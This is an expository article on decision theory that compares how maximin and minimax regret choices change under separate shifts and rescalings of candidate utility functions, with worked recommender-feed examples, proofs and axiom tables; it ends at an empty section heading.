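# How maximin and minimax regret respond when each candidate utility function is shifted or rescaled separately

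## Utility hypotheses, affine rescaling and the two worst-case rules

Maximin and minimax regret are rules for choosing when an agent cannot assign probabilities to the possibilities it faces. Maximin selects the option whose worst result is best. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option's result falls short of the best result available under the same possibility. Both rules grew out of statistics in the 1940s and early 1950s, where the unknown was a fact about the world. Formally, they apply equally when the agent is uncertain about value and does not know which of several utility functions (numerical measures of how good each option is) is correct. Each candidate function is called a *utility hypothesis*.

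This second use creates a measurement problem. A utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit, much as a thermometer scale does. This is harmless when there is only one function, but when there are several, a worst-case rule may compare values from different functions, and the choice can then depend on their arbitrary zeros and units.

### Two accounts of what people want

Suppose a company wants a recommendation system that shows people videos they value. Nobody can measure that directly, so the company rewards the system for minutes watched, a proxy that is easy to count and only roughly related to the thing itself. The viewing records then fit at least two accounts of what viewers want. On the first, people value whatever holds their attention, and the proxy is about right. On the second, they value what they are glad, a week later, to have seen. Let the *menu* (the set of options available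 in a given choice) hold three feeds: X, the most absorbing one; Z, the one viewers would endorse afterwards; and Y, a compromise. With invented utilities, the case looks like this:

| Option | Utility under hypothesis 1 | Utility under hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 6 |
| Z | 2 | 9 |

An agent can end up with such a table even when nobody has settled for a proxy, because people find it hard to state their own preferences as numbers. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) studied a standard model of sequential choice, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects a numerical reward at each step. They gave three reasons why a user will struggle to write down the reward function. The user has to turn a sense of "good" and "bad" into precise quantities, has to do so for every state and action,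 and is likely to confuse the reward for being in a state with the value of the states it leads to. Regan and Boutilier therefore let the agent keep a set of feasible reward functions, which are those consistent with bounds the user has stated, answers to earlier questions, or behaviour the agent has observed. A policy (a rule for what to do in each state) is then an option, and its expected total reward under one feasible reward function, with later rewards discounted, is its utility under one hypothesis.

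The usual response to uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. If hypothesis 1 has probability p and hypothesis 2 has probability 1 − p, X scores 1 + 9p, Y scores 6 whatever p is, and Z scores 9 − 7p. The agent then picks X if p is above 5/9, Z if p is below 3/7, and Y between those values, roughly 0.43 to 0.56. The choice depends heavily on p, but the viewing records cannot be used to estimate p if both hypotheses fit them equally well.

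Worst-case rules are meant for this situation. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician Abraham Wald considered the worst-case solution reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. Regan and Boutilier had two further reasons for preferring minimax regret to an average over a prior. It is often easier to compute, and unlike an average, it limits how much better another policy could have done. If the chosen policy has a largest regret of δ, no other policy would have done better by more than δ, whichever feasible reward function is the true one.

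### What preferences fix, and what they leave open

The utilities in the table represent preferences, which do not determine them completely. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from an agent's preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with known odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. With Amsterdam set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff that makes the traveller indifferent between a lottery over those two cities and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok gets a utility of 3/4, because the lottery's expected utility is 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1.

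The traveller's preferences did not determine the values 0 and 1. If we instead assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok gets 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. The new function, u′ = 4u + 1, represents the same preferences.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem generalises this. It assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that the preferences contain no cycles. It also assumes continuity (if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B) and independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order). Under these assumptions, some function u represents the agent as maximising expected utility, and every other function that does so has the form a·u + b, with a greater than zero. Such a function is called a positive affine transformation of u (Denti 2015, *Expected Utility*).

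One can see why without the full proof. Probabilities add up to 1, so the expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. The new function therefore ranks lotteries the same way as u when a is positive, and in reverse when a is negative. Conversely, once somebody has chosen values for two outcomes that the agent does not rank equally, tests like the traveller's determine the values of all the others. The only freedom is in choosing those two values, which is equivalent to choosing a and b.

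Temperature works the same way. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a scale made from mercury in a narrow tube, with 0 marked at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point. The temperature is how far the mercury has risen between the marks. Fahrenheit puts 32 and 212 at the same two points, so a Fahrenheit reading is 1.8 times the Celsius reading plus 32. Calling 20 °C "twice as hot" as 10 °C makes no sense, since the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the step from 20 °C to 25 °C, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 18 and 9 degrees. Arbital's *Utility function* makes the same point with an agent that assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. Doubling all three numbers, or adding 5 to each, does not change its behaviour. The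 meaningful information is that the gap from vanilla to chocolate is 60% of the gap from no ice cream to vanilla.

This freedom matters for worst-case rules because each utility function has it separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two travellers who rank the three holidays identically and are indifferent at the same odds. The holidays might range from living hell to a dream come true for one traveller and from bad to quite bad for the other, yet their preferences over lotteries would be the same. So, without some further assumption, those preferences do not show that one traveller gains more than the other from Cardiff, or is better off there. The entry is about two people, but the argument also applies to two hypotheses about what one group of viewers wants. The 6 under hypothesis 1 and the 6 under hypothesis 2 are on different scales, and no viewer's preferences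 make them the same amount.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Write M for the menu and uᵢ(x) for the utility of option x under hypothesis i. Maximin looks up the lowest utility each option has under any hypothesis and chooses the option for which that figure is highest:

maximin: choose the x in M that maximises minᵢ uᵢ(x)

For minimax regret, take one hypothesis at a time and find the best option on the menu under it. The *regret* of x is the distance by which x falls short of that best option:

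regret: Rᵢ(x) = max { uᵢ(y) : y in M } − uᵢ(x)

minimax regret: choose the x in M that minimises maxᵢ Rᵢ(x)

The first rule, maximin, is Wald's, and Sniedovich's *Wald's Mighty Maximin* recounts how it spread from statistics into many other disciplines. Wald stated the rule in terms of losses. A statistician who does not know which probability distribution generates the data chooses the procedure with the smallest worst-case risk (expected loss, including the cost of experiments). Reversing the sign turns the smallest maximum loss into the highest minimum utility. The second rule, minimax regret, goes back to *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), Leonard Savage's review of Wald's book. According to Regan and Boutilier, Savage suggested the criterion without endorsing it.

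Maximin and minimax regret coincide in some of Wald's own cases. For a hypothesis test, he set the loss at 0 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If experimenting adds nothing to the loss, the best attainable loss is 0 whatever the truth is, so regret equals loss. The two rules can disagree only when the best attainable result differs from one possibility to another.

In the table of feeds, the best utility is 10 under hypothesis 1 but 9 under hypothesis 2. Maximin compares the lowest utility in each row, which is 1 for X (10 and 1), 6 for Y (6 and 6) and 2 for Z (2 and 9). The highest of these is 6, so maximin chooses Y.

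For minimax regret, work down the columns first. Under hypothesis 1 the regrets are 10 − 10 = 0 for X, 10 − 6 = 4 for Y and 10 − 2 = 8 for Z. Under hypothesis 2 they are 9 − 1 = 8 for X, 9 − 6 = 3 for Y and 9 − 9 = 0 for Z. Now keep the larger regret in each row:

| Option | Lowest utility | Regret under hypothesis 1 | Regret under hypothesis 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
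| Y | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Y has the smallest maximum regret, 4, so minimax regret also chooses Y. Whichever hypothesis is correct, no other feed would have been better than Y by more than 4 on that hypothesis's scale.

These results assume that the agent must pick one of the three feeds. If it could also randomize among them, maximin would still choose Y, but minimax regret would choose Y with probability 8/9 and X with probability 1/9, which lowers the largest expected regret from 4 to about 3.56.

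The agreement on Y is a feature of these particular numbers. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give a two-by-two case where the rules part. One act yields 0 in the first state of the world and 20 in the second. The other yields 1 and 10. Maximin takes the second act, since 1 is more than 0. But the largest regret of the first act is only 1, while that of the second is 10, so minimax regret takes the first. (Change the 10 to 19.5 and the largest regret of the second act drops to 0.5, at which point the rules agree again.)

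Maximin seems too rigid in that example, since following it means giving up 10 in one state to gain 1 in the other. Puppe and Schlag describe its exclusive focus on the lowest-paying state as a central objection to the rule. Regan and Boutilier make a similar complaint about conservative policies. They prefer regret because it penalizes a policy for a low score only when another policy would have scored higher under the same reward function.

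Wald showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a worst-case solution is also the best choice on average under the least favourable prior, the one that makes the best achievable average as low as possible. In the feeds example, if p lies between 3/7 and 5/9, the best achievable average is 6, which Y gives. At any other p, X or Z gives a higher average. These values of p are therefore the least favourable priors, and maximin also chooses Y.

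### Which choices survive a change of scale?

Puppe and Schlag's columns are states of the world, and a single utility function evaluates the outcomes in all of them. Their 1 and their 20 are therefore on the same scale. In the table of feeds, each column has its own utility function, with its own arbitrary zero and unit. Someone else could write different numbers in all six cells and still represent the same preferences under each hypothesis.

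A rule is *invariant* to a transformation if, for every menu and every set of hypotheses, the transformation leaves the rule's choice unchanged. A single reversal therefore refutes invariance, however many examples leave the choice unchanged. The question here is which choices change when each uᵢ becomes aᵢ·uᵢ + bᵢ, with every aᵢ positive. Adding bᵢ to all the values of one hypothesis is a *shift*, and multiplying them all by aᵢ is a *scaling*. A *separate affine rescaling* gives each hypothesis its own shift and its own scaling.

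A common rescaling, with one a and one b for all the hypotheses, does not change what either rule recommends. Applying u′ = 4u + 1 to both columns, for example, turns both 6s in the row for Y into 25s and changes the units of the whole table. Applying the formula to hypothesis 1 alone gives Y 25 under one hypothesis and 6 under the other, although nobody's preferences have changed. Utilities can still be compared within each hypothesis, but there is no way to tell whether 25 under one is better than 6 under the other.

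How much this should worry the agent depends on where its numbers came from. In Regan and Boutilier's procedure, the user gives upper and lower bounds on every reward in the same units, so the feasible reward functions share a scale, and rescaling one of them separately would discard information the user gave. The two accounts of what viewers want have no such common source. If each column represents only preferences over lotteries, the original table and one with separately rescaled columns describe the same situation equally well, and an agent that chose Y from one and Z from the other would be responding to the notation. Maximin and minimax regret respond differently to separate rescaling.

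## Direct proofs of what shifts and scalings do to each rule

Suppose that under hypothesis i every utility uᵢ(x) becomes aᵢ·uᵢ(x) + bᵢ, with aᵢ positive. Regret is the difference between two utilities under the same hypothesis, and both of them pick up the same constant:

new Rᵢ(x) = max { aᵢ·uᵢ(y) + bᵢ : y in M } − (aᵢ·uᵢ(x) + bᵢ)

= aᵢ·max { uᵢ(y) : y in M } + bᵢ − aᵢ·uᵢ(x) − bᵢ

= aᵢ·Rᵢ(x)

The second line follows from the first because a positive affine map does not change which option is best. The constants bᵢ cancel, so minimax regret is invariant to separate shifts, but the multipliers remain. If they are all equal, every regret changes in the same proportion and the same row still has the smallest maximum. If they differ, some columns of regrets grow relative to others.

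Wilson, in *Two Families of Scale-Invariant Regret, and their Monotonicity Properties*, proves the same result for a common type of problem. Each option has scores on several objectives, and each hypothesis is a list of weights w, so an option's utility is its weighted sum of scores. Multiplying the weights by r multiplies the regret by r. Shifting the baselines of the objectives by δ, for example by measuring cost from a different zero, does not change regret. This shift adds w·δ to every option's utility under weights w, so the amount added differs between lists of weights.

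Maximin compares the utilities themselves, so nothing cancels. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, has a small table of dollar payoffs that shows the difference, with each dollar worth one unit of utility:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| a₂ | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| a₃ | 4 | 18 | 7 |

The largest regrets for a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 20, 9 and 12, so minimax regret selects a₂. The lowest payoffs are 2, 1 and 4, so maximin selects a₃. Now suppose the agent also receives $20 in state 3, whichever action they took. The regrets stay the same, but the lowest payoffs become 10, 1 and 4, so maximin now selects a₁.

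In Bonanno's table the agent can defend that move. The $20 is real money, so state 3 is no longer a worry and it makes sense to focus on the other states. If the columns are utility hypotheses, though, adding 20 to one of them may only change its zero point, and then the agent has no such defence.

### Maximin is safe only under one common map

A common affine map does maximin no harm. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, prove this for an agent that picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected total reward over a set of reward functions, which is maximin with policies as the options. Multiply every reward function by the same positive b and add the same c at every time step. In an episode of T steps, an expected total of V becomes bV + cT, for every policy and every reward function. The lowest total of each policy goes through the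 same map, so the policy that had the highest one still has it. (The fixed episode length matters. If some policies could end the episode early, the constant would add less to their totals than to others', and it would not be a shift at all.)

Nothing weaker than a common map will do. Suppose hypothesis 1 goes through an affine map f₁ and hypothesis 2 through a different one, f₂, both increasing. Since the maps differ, there is some number t at which they give different values. Say f₁(t) is less than f₂(t); if it is the other way round, swap the labels. Now take two options, with ε a small positive number and L a large one:

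P = (t − ε, L)

Q = (t, t − 2ε)

Before the maps are applied, the lowest utility of P is t − ε and that of Q is t − 2ε, so maximin chooses P. Afterwards, P's lowest utility is at most f₁(t − ε), and both of Q's utilities are higher than that. The first, f₁(t), is higher because f₁ is increasing. The second, f₂(t − 2ε), is higher when ε is small enough, because it is then close to f₂(t), which exceeds f₁(t). So maximin now chooses Q. If there are further hypotheses, we can give P and Q the same very high utility under each of them, so that the lowest utility of P or Q never occurs there.

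With t = 6 and ε = 1, the options are P = (5, 100) and Q = (6, 4). Maximin chooses P, because its minimum utility is 5 and Q's is 4. Adding 5 to the utilities under hypothesis 2 alone changes the options to P = (5, 105) and Q = (6, 9). Maximin then chooses Q, because its minimum is now 6 and P's is still 5.

### Minimax regret is safe only under one common multiplier

Two options are enough to show the corresponding limit for minimax regret. Suppose X′ is better than Y′ by d₁ under hypothesis 1, Y′ is better than X′ by d₂ under hypothesis 2, and the two are equally good under any other hypothesis. The largest regret of X′ is then d₂ and that of Y′ is d₁. The rule therefore chooses the option that is better under the hypothesis with more at stake, which is X′ when d₁ is bigger than d₂.

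After scaling, the stakes are a₁d₁ and a₂d₂. If a₂ is larger than a₁, we can choose d₁ and d₂ so that d₁/d₂ lies between 1 and a₂/a₁. Then d₁ is larger than d₂ but a₁d₁ is smaller than a₂d₂, so the choice flips from X′ to Y′. For example, if d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 2, doubling hypothesis 2 changes the comparison from 3 against 2 to 3 against 4. If a₁ is larger, the same argument works with the hypotheses swapped. Any two unequal multipliers therefore reverse some choice.

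So minimax regret's choice is guaranteed to stay the same when each hypothesis has its own shift bᵢ, as long as all share one scale factor a, while maximin's is guaranteed only when all share both a and b. Minimax regret therefore requires less comparability between the utility functions, but the sizes of gains under different hypotheses must still be comparable.

### Exact thresholds for the three feeds

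In these proofs, we can choose any menu that suits the argument. On a fixed menu, a utility function can usually be shifted or rescaled somewhat without changing the choice. The three feeds, X = (10, 1), Y = (6, 6) and Z = (2, 9), show how much.

Adding b to every utility under hypothesis 2 makes the lowest utilities min(10, 1 + b) for X, min(6, 6 + b) for Y and min(2, 9 + b) for Z. When b is very negative, every feed has its lowest utility under hypothesis 2, so maximin picks Z, which has the highest utility under that hypothesis. As b increases, Y overtakes Z when 6 + b reaches 2, at b = −4, and X overtakes Y when 1 + b reaches 6, at b = 5. The largest regrets for X, Y and Z remain 8, 4 and 8 for every b.

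Multiplying the utilities under hypothesis 2 by k instead gives X = (10, k), Y = (6, 6k) and Z = (2, 9k). Maximin selects Z until 6k reaches 2, at k = 1/3, then Y until k reaches 6, and then X. The largest regrets are 8k for X, the larger of 4 and 3k for Y, and 8 for Z. Minimax regret therefore selects X until 8k reaches 4, at k = 1/2, then Y until 3k reaches 8, at k = 8/3, and then Z.

| Change to hypothesis 2 | Maximin | Minimax regret |
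|---|---|---|
| Add b | Z below −4, Y from −4 to 5, X above 5 | Y for every b |
| Multiply by k | Z below 1/3, Y from 1/3 to 6, X above 6 | X below 1/2, Y from 1/2 to 8/3, Z above 8/3 |

At each threshold the two neighbouring feeds tie. Y remains the choice over a wider range of k under maximin, where the upper end of the range is 18 times the lower, than under minimax regret, where the ratio is a little over 5. On this menu, then, minimax regret is unaffected by shifts but somewhat more sensitive than maximin to scalings.

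### Why the two rules move in opposite directions

When k = 10, the same change of unit leads maximin to recommend X and minimax regret to recommend Z.

All the utilities here are positive, so a larger k raises every value under hypothesis 2. Eventually every feed has its lowest value under hypothesis 1, and maximin chooses X, the best feed under that hypothesis. Regrets under hypothesis 2 also grow with k and eventually determine the worst case, so minimax regret chooses Z, the best feed under hypothesis 2. Scaling up a hypothesis's utilities gives that hypothesis more influence over minimax regret and, when utilities are positive, less over maximin.

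Maximin responds differently when the utilities are negative. Subtracting 10 from all six numbers, a common shift that affects neither rule, gives the feeds X = (0, −9), Y = (−4, −4) and Z = (−8, −1). If we then multiply hypothesis 2 by k, a larger k makes its values worse. As k increases, maximin moves from X to Y at k = 4/9 and from Y to Z at k = 2, in the same direction as minimax regret.

Subtracting 5 makes the feeds X = (5, −4), Y = (1, 1) and Z = (−3, 4). For any positive k, X and Z each have a negative value and Y has none, so maximin always chooses Y.

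| Subtracted from all six utilities before scaling | What maximin does as k rises |
|---|---|
| 0 | Z, then Y, then X |
| 5 | Y throughout |
| 10 | X, then Y, then Z |

The thresholds for minimax regret are 1/2 and 8/3 in all three cases. For maximin, we therefore cannot tell even the direction in which a change of unit affects the choice without knowing where the zero is, and a preference over lotteries does not determine the zero.

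### Minimax regret is maximin with the zero at the best option

There is a simple connection between the two rules. For each hypothesis, subtract the utility of its best option on the menu:

vᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) − max { uᵢ(y) : y in M } = −Rᵢ(x)

The best option under each hypothesis now has utility 0, and every other option's is negative. The lowest of the vᵢ(x) is minus the largest regret of x, so maximizing the lowest value minimizes the largest regret. Minimax regret on the original utilities is therefore maximin on the adjusted ones. For the feeds, the adjusted values are X = (0, −8), Y = (−4, −3) and Z = (−8, 0), with lowest values −8, −4 and −8.

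This explains both halves of the earlier result. The subtraction cancels any shift before maximin is applied, but it doesn't cancel rescaling. Since no adjusted value is above zero, a larger multiplier always works in the same direction as in the last row of the table above.

Maximin and minimax regret therefore also coincide, as in Wald's hypothesis tests, whenever every column already has the same maximum. If that maximum is m, an option's largest regret is m minus its lowest utility. *Weighted regret-based likelihood* (2013) contains another example, in which the options are bets that pay 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise. The bet on a certain event pays 1 in every state, so regret is always 1 minus the payoff. A single utility function covers all the states there, so a payoff of 1 has the same utility in each. When the columns are different candidate utility functions, the modeller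 has imposed any maximum they share.

Puppe and Schlag use the same idea inside a proof, but they equalise the maxima by changing the options, not the utility scale. They mix every option with a fixed extra lottery, chosen so that the best expected payoff is the same in every state. In the feeds example, we could flip a fair coin. On heads the viewers get the chosen feed, and on tails they get a fixed alternative worth 0 under hypothesis 1 and 1 under hypothesis 2. The expected utilities are then X = (5, 1), Y = (3, 3.5) and Z = (1, 5). The maximum is now 5 under both hypotheses, and every regret is half what it was.

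Adding a constant to one candidate utility function cannot change the minimax regret choice, but adding an option can, because regret under each hypothesis is measured from the best option on the menu. Adding a fourth feed, W = (0, 15), raises the best utility under hypothesis 2 from 9 to 15, which adds 6 to the regret of X, Y and Z under that hypothesis. The largest regrets are now 14 for X, 9 for Y, 8 for Z and 10 for W, so minimax regret switches from Y to Z, even though the utilities of Y and Z have not changed. Maximin stays with Y. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option with the lowest cost in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds one new option with suitable costs.

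### Lotteries remove the jumps but not the dependence

So far the choice has jumped from one feed to another at a threshold. If the agent can randomise, the choice can change gradually. Puppe and Schlag define both rules for this case by replacing each utility with an expected utility. Shifting or rescaling a utility function shifts or rescales its expected utility in the same way, so the proofs above apply unchanged.

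Take minimax regret with hypothesis 2 multiplied by k. X has regrets (0, 8k), Y has (4, 3k) and Z has (8, 0). The best lottery makes the expected regret equal under both hypotheses, because otherwise the agent could move some probability and lower the larger one. When k is below 4/3, Y on its own has the larger regret under hypothesis 1, so the agent mixes in some X. If q is the probability of Y, the two expected regrets are 4q and k(8 − 5q), and setting them equal gives

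q = 8k / (4 + 5k)

At k = 1, this is the lottery already given for the original table, with probability 8/9 on Y and 1/9 on X. When k is above 4/3, the agent mixes Y with Z instead of X, choosing Z with probability (3k − 4)/(3k + 4). At k = 10, the probabilities are 13/17 on Z and 4/17 on Y.

The same method works for maximin, except that the agent equalises expected utilities:

| k | Maximin | Minimax regret |
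|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5/11 Y, 6/11 Z | 5/13 X, 8/13 Y |
| 1 | Y | 1/9 X, 8/9 Y |
| 4/3 | 3/16 X, 13/16 Y | Y |
| 10 | X | 4/17 Y, 13/17 Z |

With lotteries, a small error in k only slightly changes what the agent does, which is something of an improvement. But the dependence on k is worse in another way, because every change in k now changes the probabilities. Without lotteries, minimax regret chose Y for every k between 1/2 and 8/3, so it was enough for a modeller to get the units roughly right.

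Shifts behave the same way under maximin. When b is added to hypothesis 2, for b between 0 and 9, maximin puts probability b/9 on X and the rest on Y. At b = 1 this is the lottery that minimax regret recommends, because both hypotheses then have a maximum of 10.

Maximin over lotteries avoids this problem in one setting. *Maxmin under risk* (Maccheroni, 2002) starts from a single ranking of lotteries, held by a conservative decision maker who is unsure how to evaluate the outcomes. It gives the conditions under which some set of utility functions reproduces that ranking when each lottery is ranked by its worst expected utility over the set. Because the functions are derived from one ranking, it also constrains how their scales relate, and rescaling one function separately could misrepresent it. An agent that starts with several unrelated hypotheses has no such ranking to constrain their scales.

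### Including every rescaled copy does not help

If the scales are arbitrary, one might treat them as uncertain too. For every hypothesis u, one would add all the functions a·u + b, for every positive a and every b, to the hypothesis set and apply the worst-case rule to the enlarged set. The answer could not then depend on which of these functions the modeller started with.

Without bounds on the shift b, every option has a worst case of minus infinity under maximin, so all options tie. Shifts do not affect minimax regret, but without bounds on the scaling a, any option with positive regret under at least one hypothesis has an infinite largest regret. Only options that are best under every hypothesis avoid this, with a largest regret of 0. As Wilson notes, this is why the set of weights has to be bounded. An agent that has such an option does not need minimax regret to find it, and the feeds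 have no such option.

Including only some of the copies does not help either. Eysenbach and Levine show that adding copies shifted upward leaves the maximin problem unchanged, because a copy that is better everywhere is never the worst case. They also caution that their result on common maps applies to each transformed set separately. A policy that is optimal for a set of reward functions is also optimal for the set with every reward doubled and for the set with 5 added to every reward, but it need not be optimal for the union of all three sets.

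If the modeller allows only multipliers between 1/K and K, with the same range for every hypothesis, the worst case for regret uses the largest multiplier. Every regret is then multiplied by K, so minimax regret makes the same choice as it did with the original utilities. The enlarged set still depends on the original units, which are in the middle of the range, even though it looks agnostic about units. Giving each hypothesis its own upper limit has the same effect as scaling each utility function by its limit.

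In practice, people usually do the opposite and keep one copy of each function. Wilson's example of a bounded set is weights that sum to one. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses weight vectors of length one. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) considers utility functions for rewards between a and b, sets u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1 for each, and remarks that this does not affect the preferences. That is true of each function individually, but the choice of normalisation can affect a worst case over several functions, because two normalisations that both preserve each function's preferences can differ by a separate scaling of each function.

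Minimax regret can choose different options depending on whether each hypothesis's weights must sum to one or have length one. Let option G score 6 on a first objective and 0 on a second, and let H score 0 and 16. One hypothesis counts only the first objective, with weights (1, 0), and prefers G by 6 under either convention. The other counts both objectives equally and prefers H. If its weights must sum to one, they are (1/2, 1/2), H is better by 5, and minimax regret chooses G. If they must have length one, they are about (0.71, 0.71), H is better by about 7.07, and minimax regret chooses H. Range-normalised regret, a different rule that divides each hypothesis's regret by the range of its utilities on the menu, would give the same result under both conventions.

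## Axioms that single out maximin and minimax regret

The proofs so far start from the rules and show how a change of scale affects their choices. Economists and statisticians have also started from conditions that a sensible rule should meet and worked out which rules meet them. They studied choice under complete ignorance, where the columns of the table are possible states of the world and the agent has no probabilities for them.

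### Milnor's axioms

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared several rules against a list of such conditions, or axioms. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz characterised a related rule before Milnor's paper appeared, using axioms from a discussion paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff.

The table covers maximin, minimax regret and equal-weight averaging, which chooses the option with the highest average utility across the states.

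| Axiom | In plain words | Maximin | Minimax regret | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all the options on a menu, with ties allowed | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | Renaming options or states changes nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong domination | An option that is better in every state ranks higher | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds along a converging sequence of menus does not reverse at the limit | yes | yes | yes |
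| Convexity | A coin toss between two tied options is at least as good as either | yes | yes | yes |
| Column duplication | Listing a state twice changes nothing | yes | yes | no |
| Column linearity | Adding a constant to every payoff in one state changes nothing | no | yes | yes |
| Row adjunction | Adding an option does not change how the others rank | yes | no | yes |
| Special row adjunction | The same, but only if the added option is not the sole best one in any state | yes | yes | yes |

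Column linearity is another name for invariance to separate shifts. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call it "bonus invariance", meaning that a bonus or penalty in one state should not change the agent's choice. Row adjunction is menu independence. All three rules also satisfy Milnor's axiom about multiplying the whole table by one positive number or adding one constant to all of it. None of his axioms concerns multiplying the payoffs in a single state.

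Milnor showed that maximin is the only rule that satisfies the first six axioms in the table plus row adjunction. Minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies the same six plus column linearity and special row adjunction. Fewer axioms single out averaging, which is the only rule that satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong domination, column linearity and row adjunction.

The proof for maximin, which Puppe and Schlag outline, shows in steps that only an option's lowest payoff matters. By symmetry and row adjunction, (2, 6) and (6, 2) tie, so the order of the payoffs does not matter. Listing the second state twice turns these options into (2, 6, 6) and (6, 2, 2), which still tie by column duplication. So the number of states with each payoff does not matter either. Strong domination and continuity extend this to payoffs in between, which leaves only the lowest and the highest. Finally, (2,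 2, 6) and (2, 6, 2) tie, and a coin toss between them gives (2, 4, 4). By convexity the toss is at least as good as either option, so raising the highest payoff from 4 to 6 does not make an option better. Repeating this step brings the highest payoff as close to 2 as we like, so only the lowest payoff matters.

Convexity makes this rule pessimistic. Without it, the other axioms also allow Hurwicz's rule, which scores an option by a fixed weighted average of its best and worst payoffs.

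For minimax regret, column linearity lets us shift the columns until they all have the same maximum. Minimax regret and maximin agree on such a table, and the rest of the proof follows the one for maximin.

### Ignoring shifts means averaging or depending on the menu

The theorem on averaging matters most here, because it limits what any shift-invariant rule can be. The argument is short when there are two columns. Take the feeds X = (10, 1) and Y = (6, 6). Row adjunction lets us add a hypothetical option Y′ = (5.5, 5.5), whose total of 11 matches X's, without changing how X and Y rank against each other. Column linearity lets us subtract 5.5 from the first column and 1 from the second, which turns X into (4.5, 0) and Y′ into (0, 4.5). These have the same entries in swapped positions, so by symmetry X and Y′ tie. Y is better than Y′ in both columns, so by strong domination Y ranks above Y′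 and therefore above X.

The same steps work for any two options, and the one with the higher total always ranks higher. With more columns, we repeat the subtraction, re-sorting the entries of each row between subtractions, until both rows contain only zeros. So if a rule orders the options on each menu, treats the columns symmetrically, respects strong domination and ignores separate shifts, either it ranks options by their totals or its ranking depends on the menu. Social choice theory has a parallel theorem about adding up different people's utilities.

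Minimax regret resolves the conflict by allowing menu dependence, so its ranking of two options can change when another option is added. This dependence doesn't show when there are only two options and two columns. In that case, minimax regret chooses the option with the larger advantage in the column that favours it, which is also the option with the higher total across columns. With more options or more columns, minimax regret and the rule of choosing the highest total can choose differently.

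Suppose the company adds a fourth feed, V = (−10, 20), to the original three:

| Option | Utilities | Largest regret without V | Largest regret with V |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (10, 1) | 8 | 19 |
| Y | (6, 6) | 4 | 14 |
| Z | (2, 9) | 8 | 11 |
| V | (−10, 20) | – | 20 |

Adding V changes the minimax regret choice from Y to Z, even though all three rules rank V last. V has the lowest minimum, the lowest total and the largest regret of the four feeds. The feed W = (0, 15) had the same effect earlier, but W has a higher total than any of the original feeds, so one could argue that it should affect the choice.

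Puppe and Schlag study another shift-invariant rule, *maximin joy*, which measures how far each option exceeds the worst one on the menu in each state and chooses the option whose smallest excess is largest. For the original feeds X, Y and Z, the smallest excesses are 0, 4 and 0, so the rule chooses Y. Adding V lowers the worst utility in the first column to −10. The smallest excesses of X, Y and Z become 0, 5 and 8, so the rule switches to Z. Maximin joy therefore also depends on the menu, as the theorem implies.

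Averaging has no such problem with V, but it violates column duplication. Suppose a modeller splits hypothesis 1 into two versions that assign the same utilities to every feed. The totals of X, Y and Z become 21, 18 and 13, and averaging switches from Y to X. If the modeller splits hypothesis 2 instead, the totals are 12, 18 and 20, and averaging picks Z. Listing a hypothesis twice affects averaging in the same way as doubling all its utilities.

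Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, regards column duplication as the property that best captures complete ignorance, since it means that dividing a state into substates doesn't affect the decision. An agent that adopts column duplication along with ordering, symmetry, strong domination and column linearity has to accept menu dependence. This is because averaging is the only rule that satisfies those other four axioms and menu independence, and it violates column duplication.

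Maskin proposed a weaker axiom than column linearity, independence of non-discriminating states, which says that a state in which every option is equally good should not affect the choice. Maximin violates this plausible-sounding axiom, and in a way that depends on an arbitrary zero. If we add a third hypothesis under which all three feeds are worth 0, every feed has a minimum of 0 and maximin can no longer separate them, but if the hypothesis assigns 100 to each feed, maximin still chooses Y. Maskin showed that even this weaker axiom leads to averaging when combined with ordering, menu independence, symmetry, continuity, invariance to a common affine map, and the requirement never to choose an option when another is at least as good in every state and better in some state.

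A lexicographic version of maximin does satisfy Maskin's axiom. It breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on. With the third hypothesis at 0, it chooses Y. Its choices can still change when utility functions are shifted separately, and it is not continuous.

### Chernoff's objection and the replies to it

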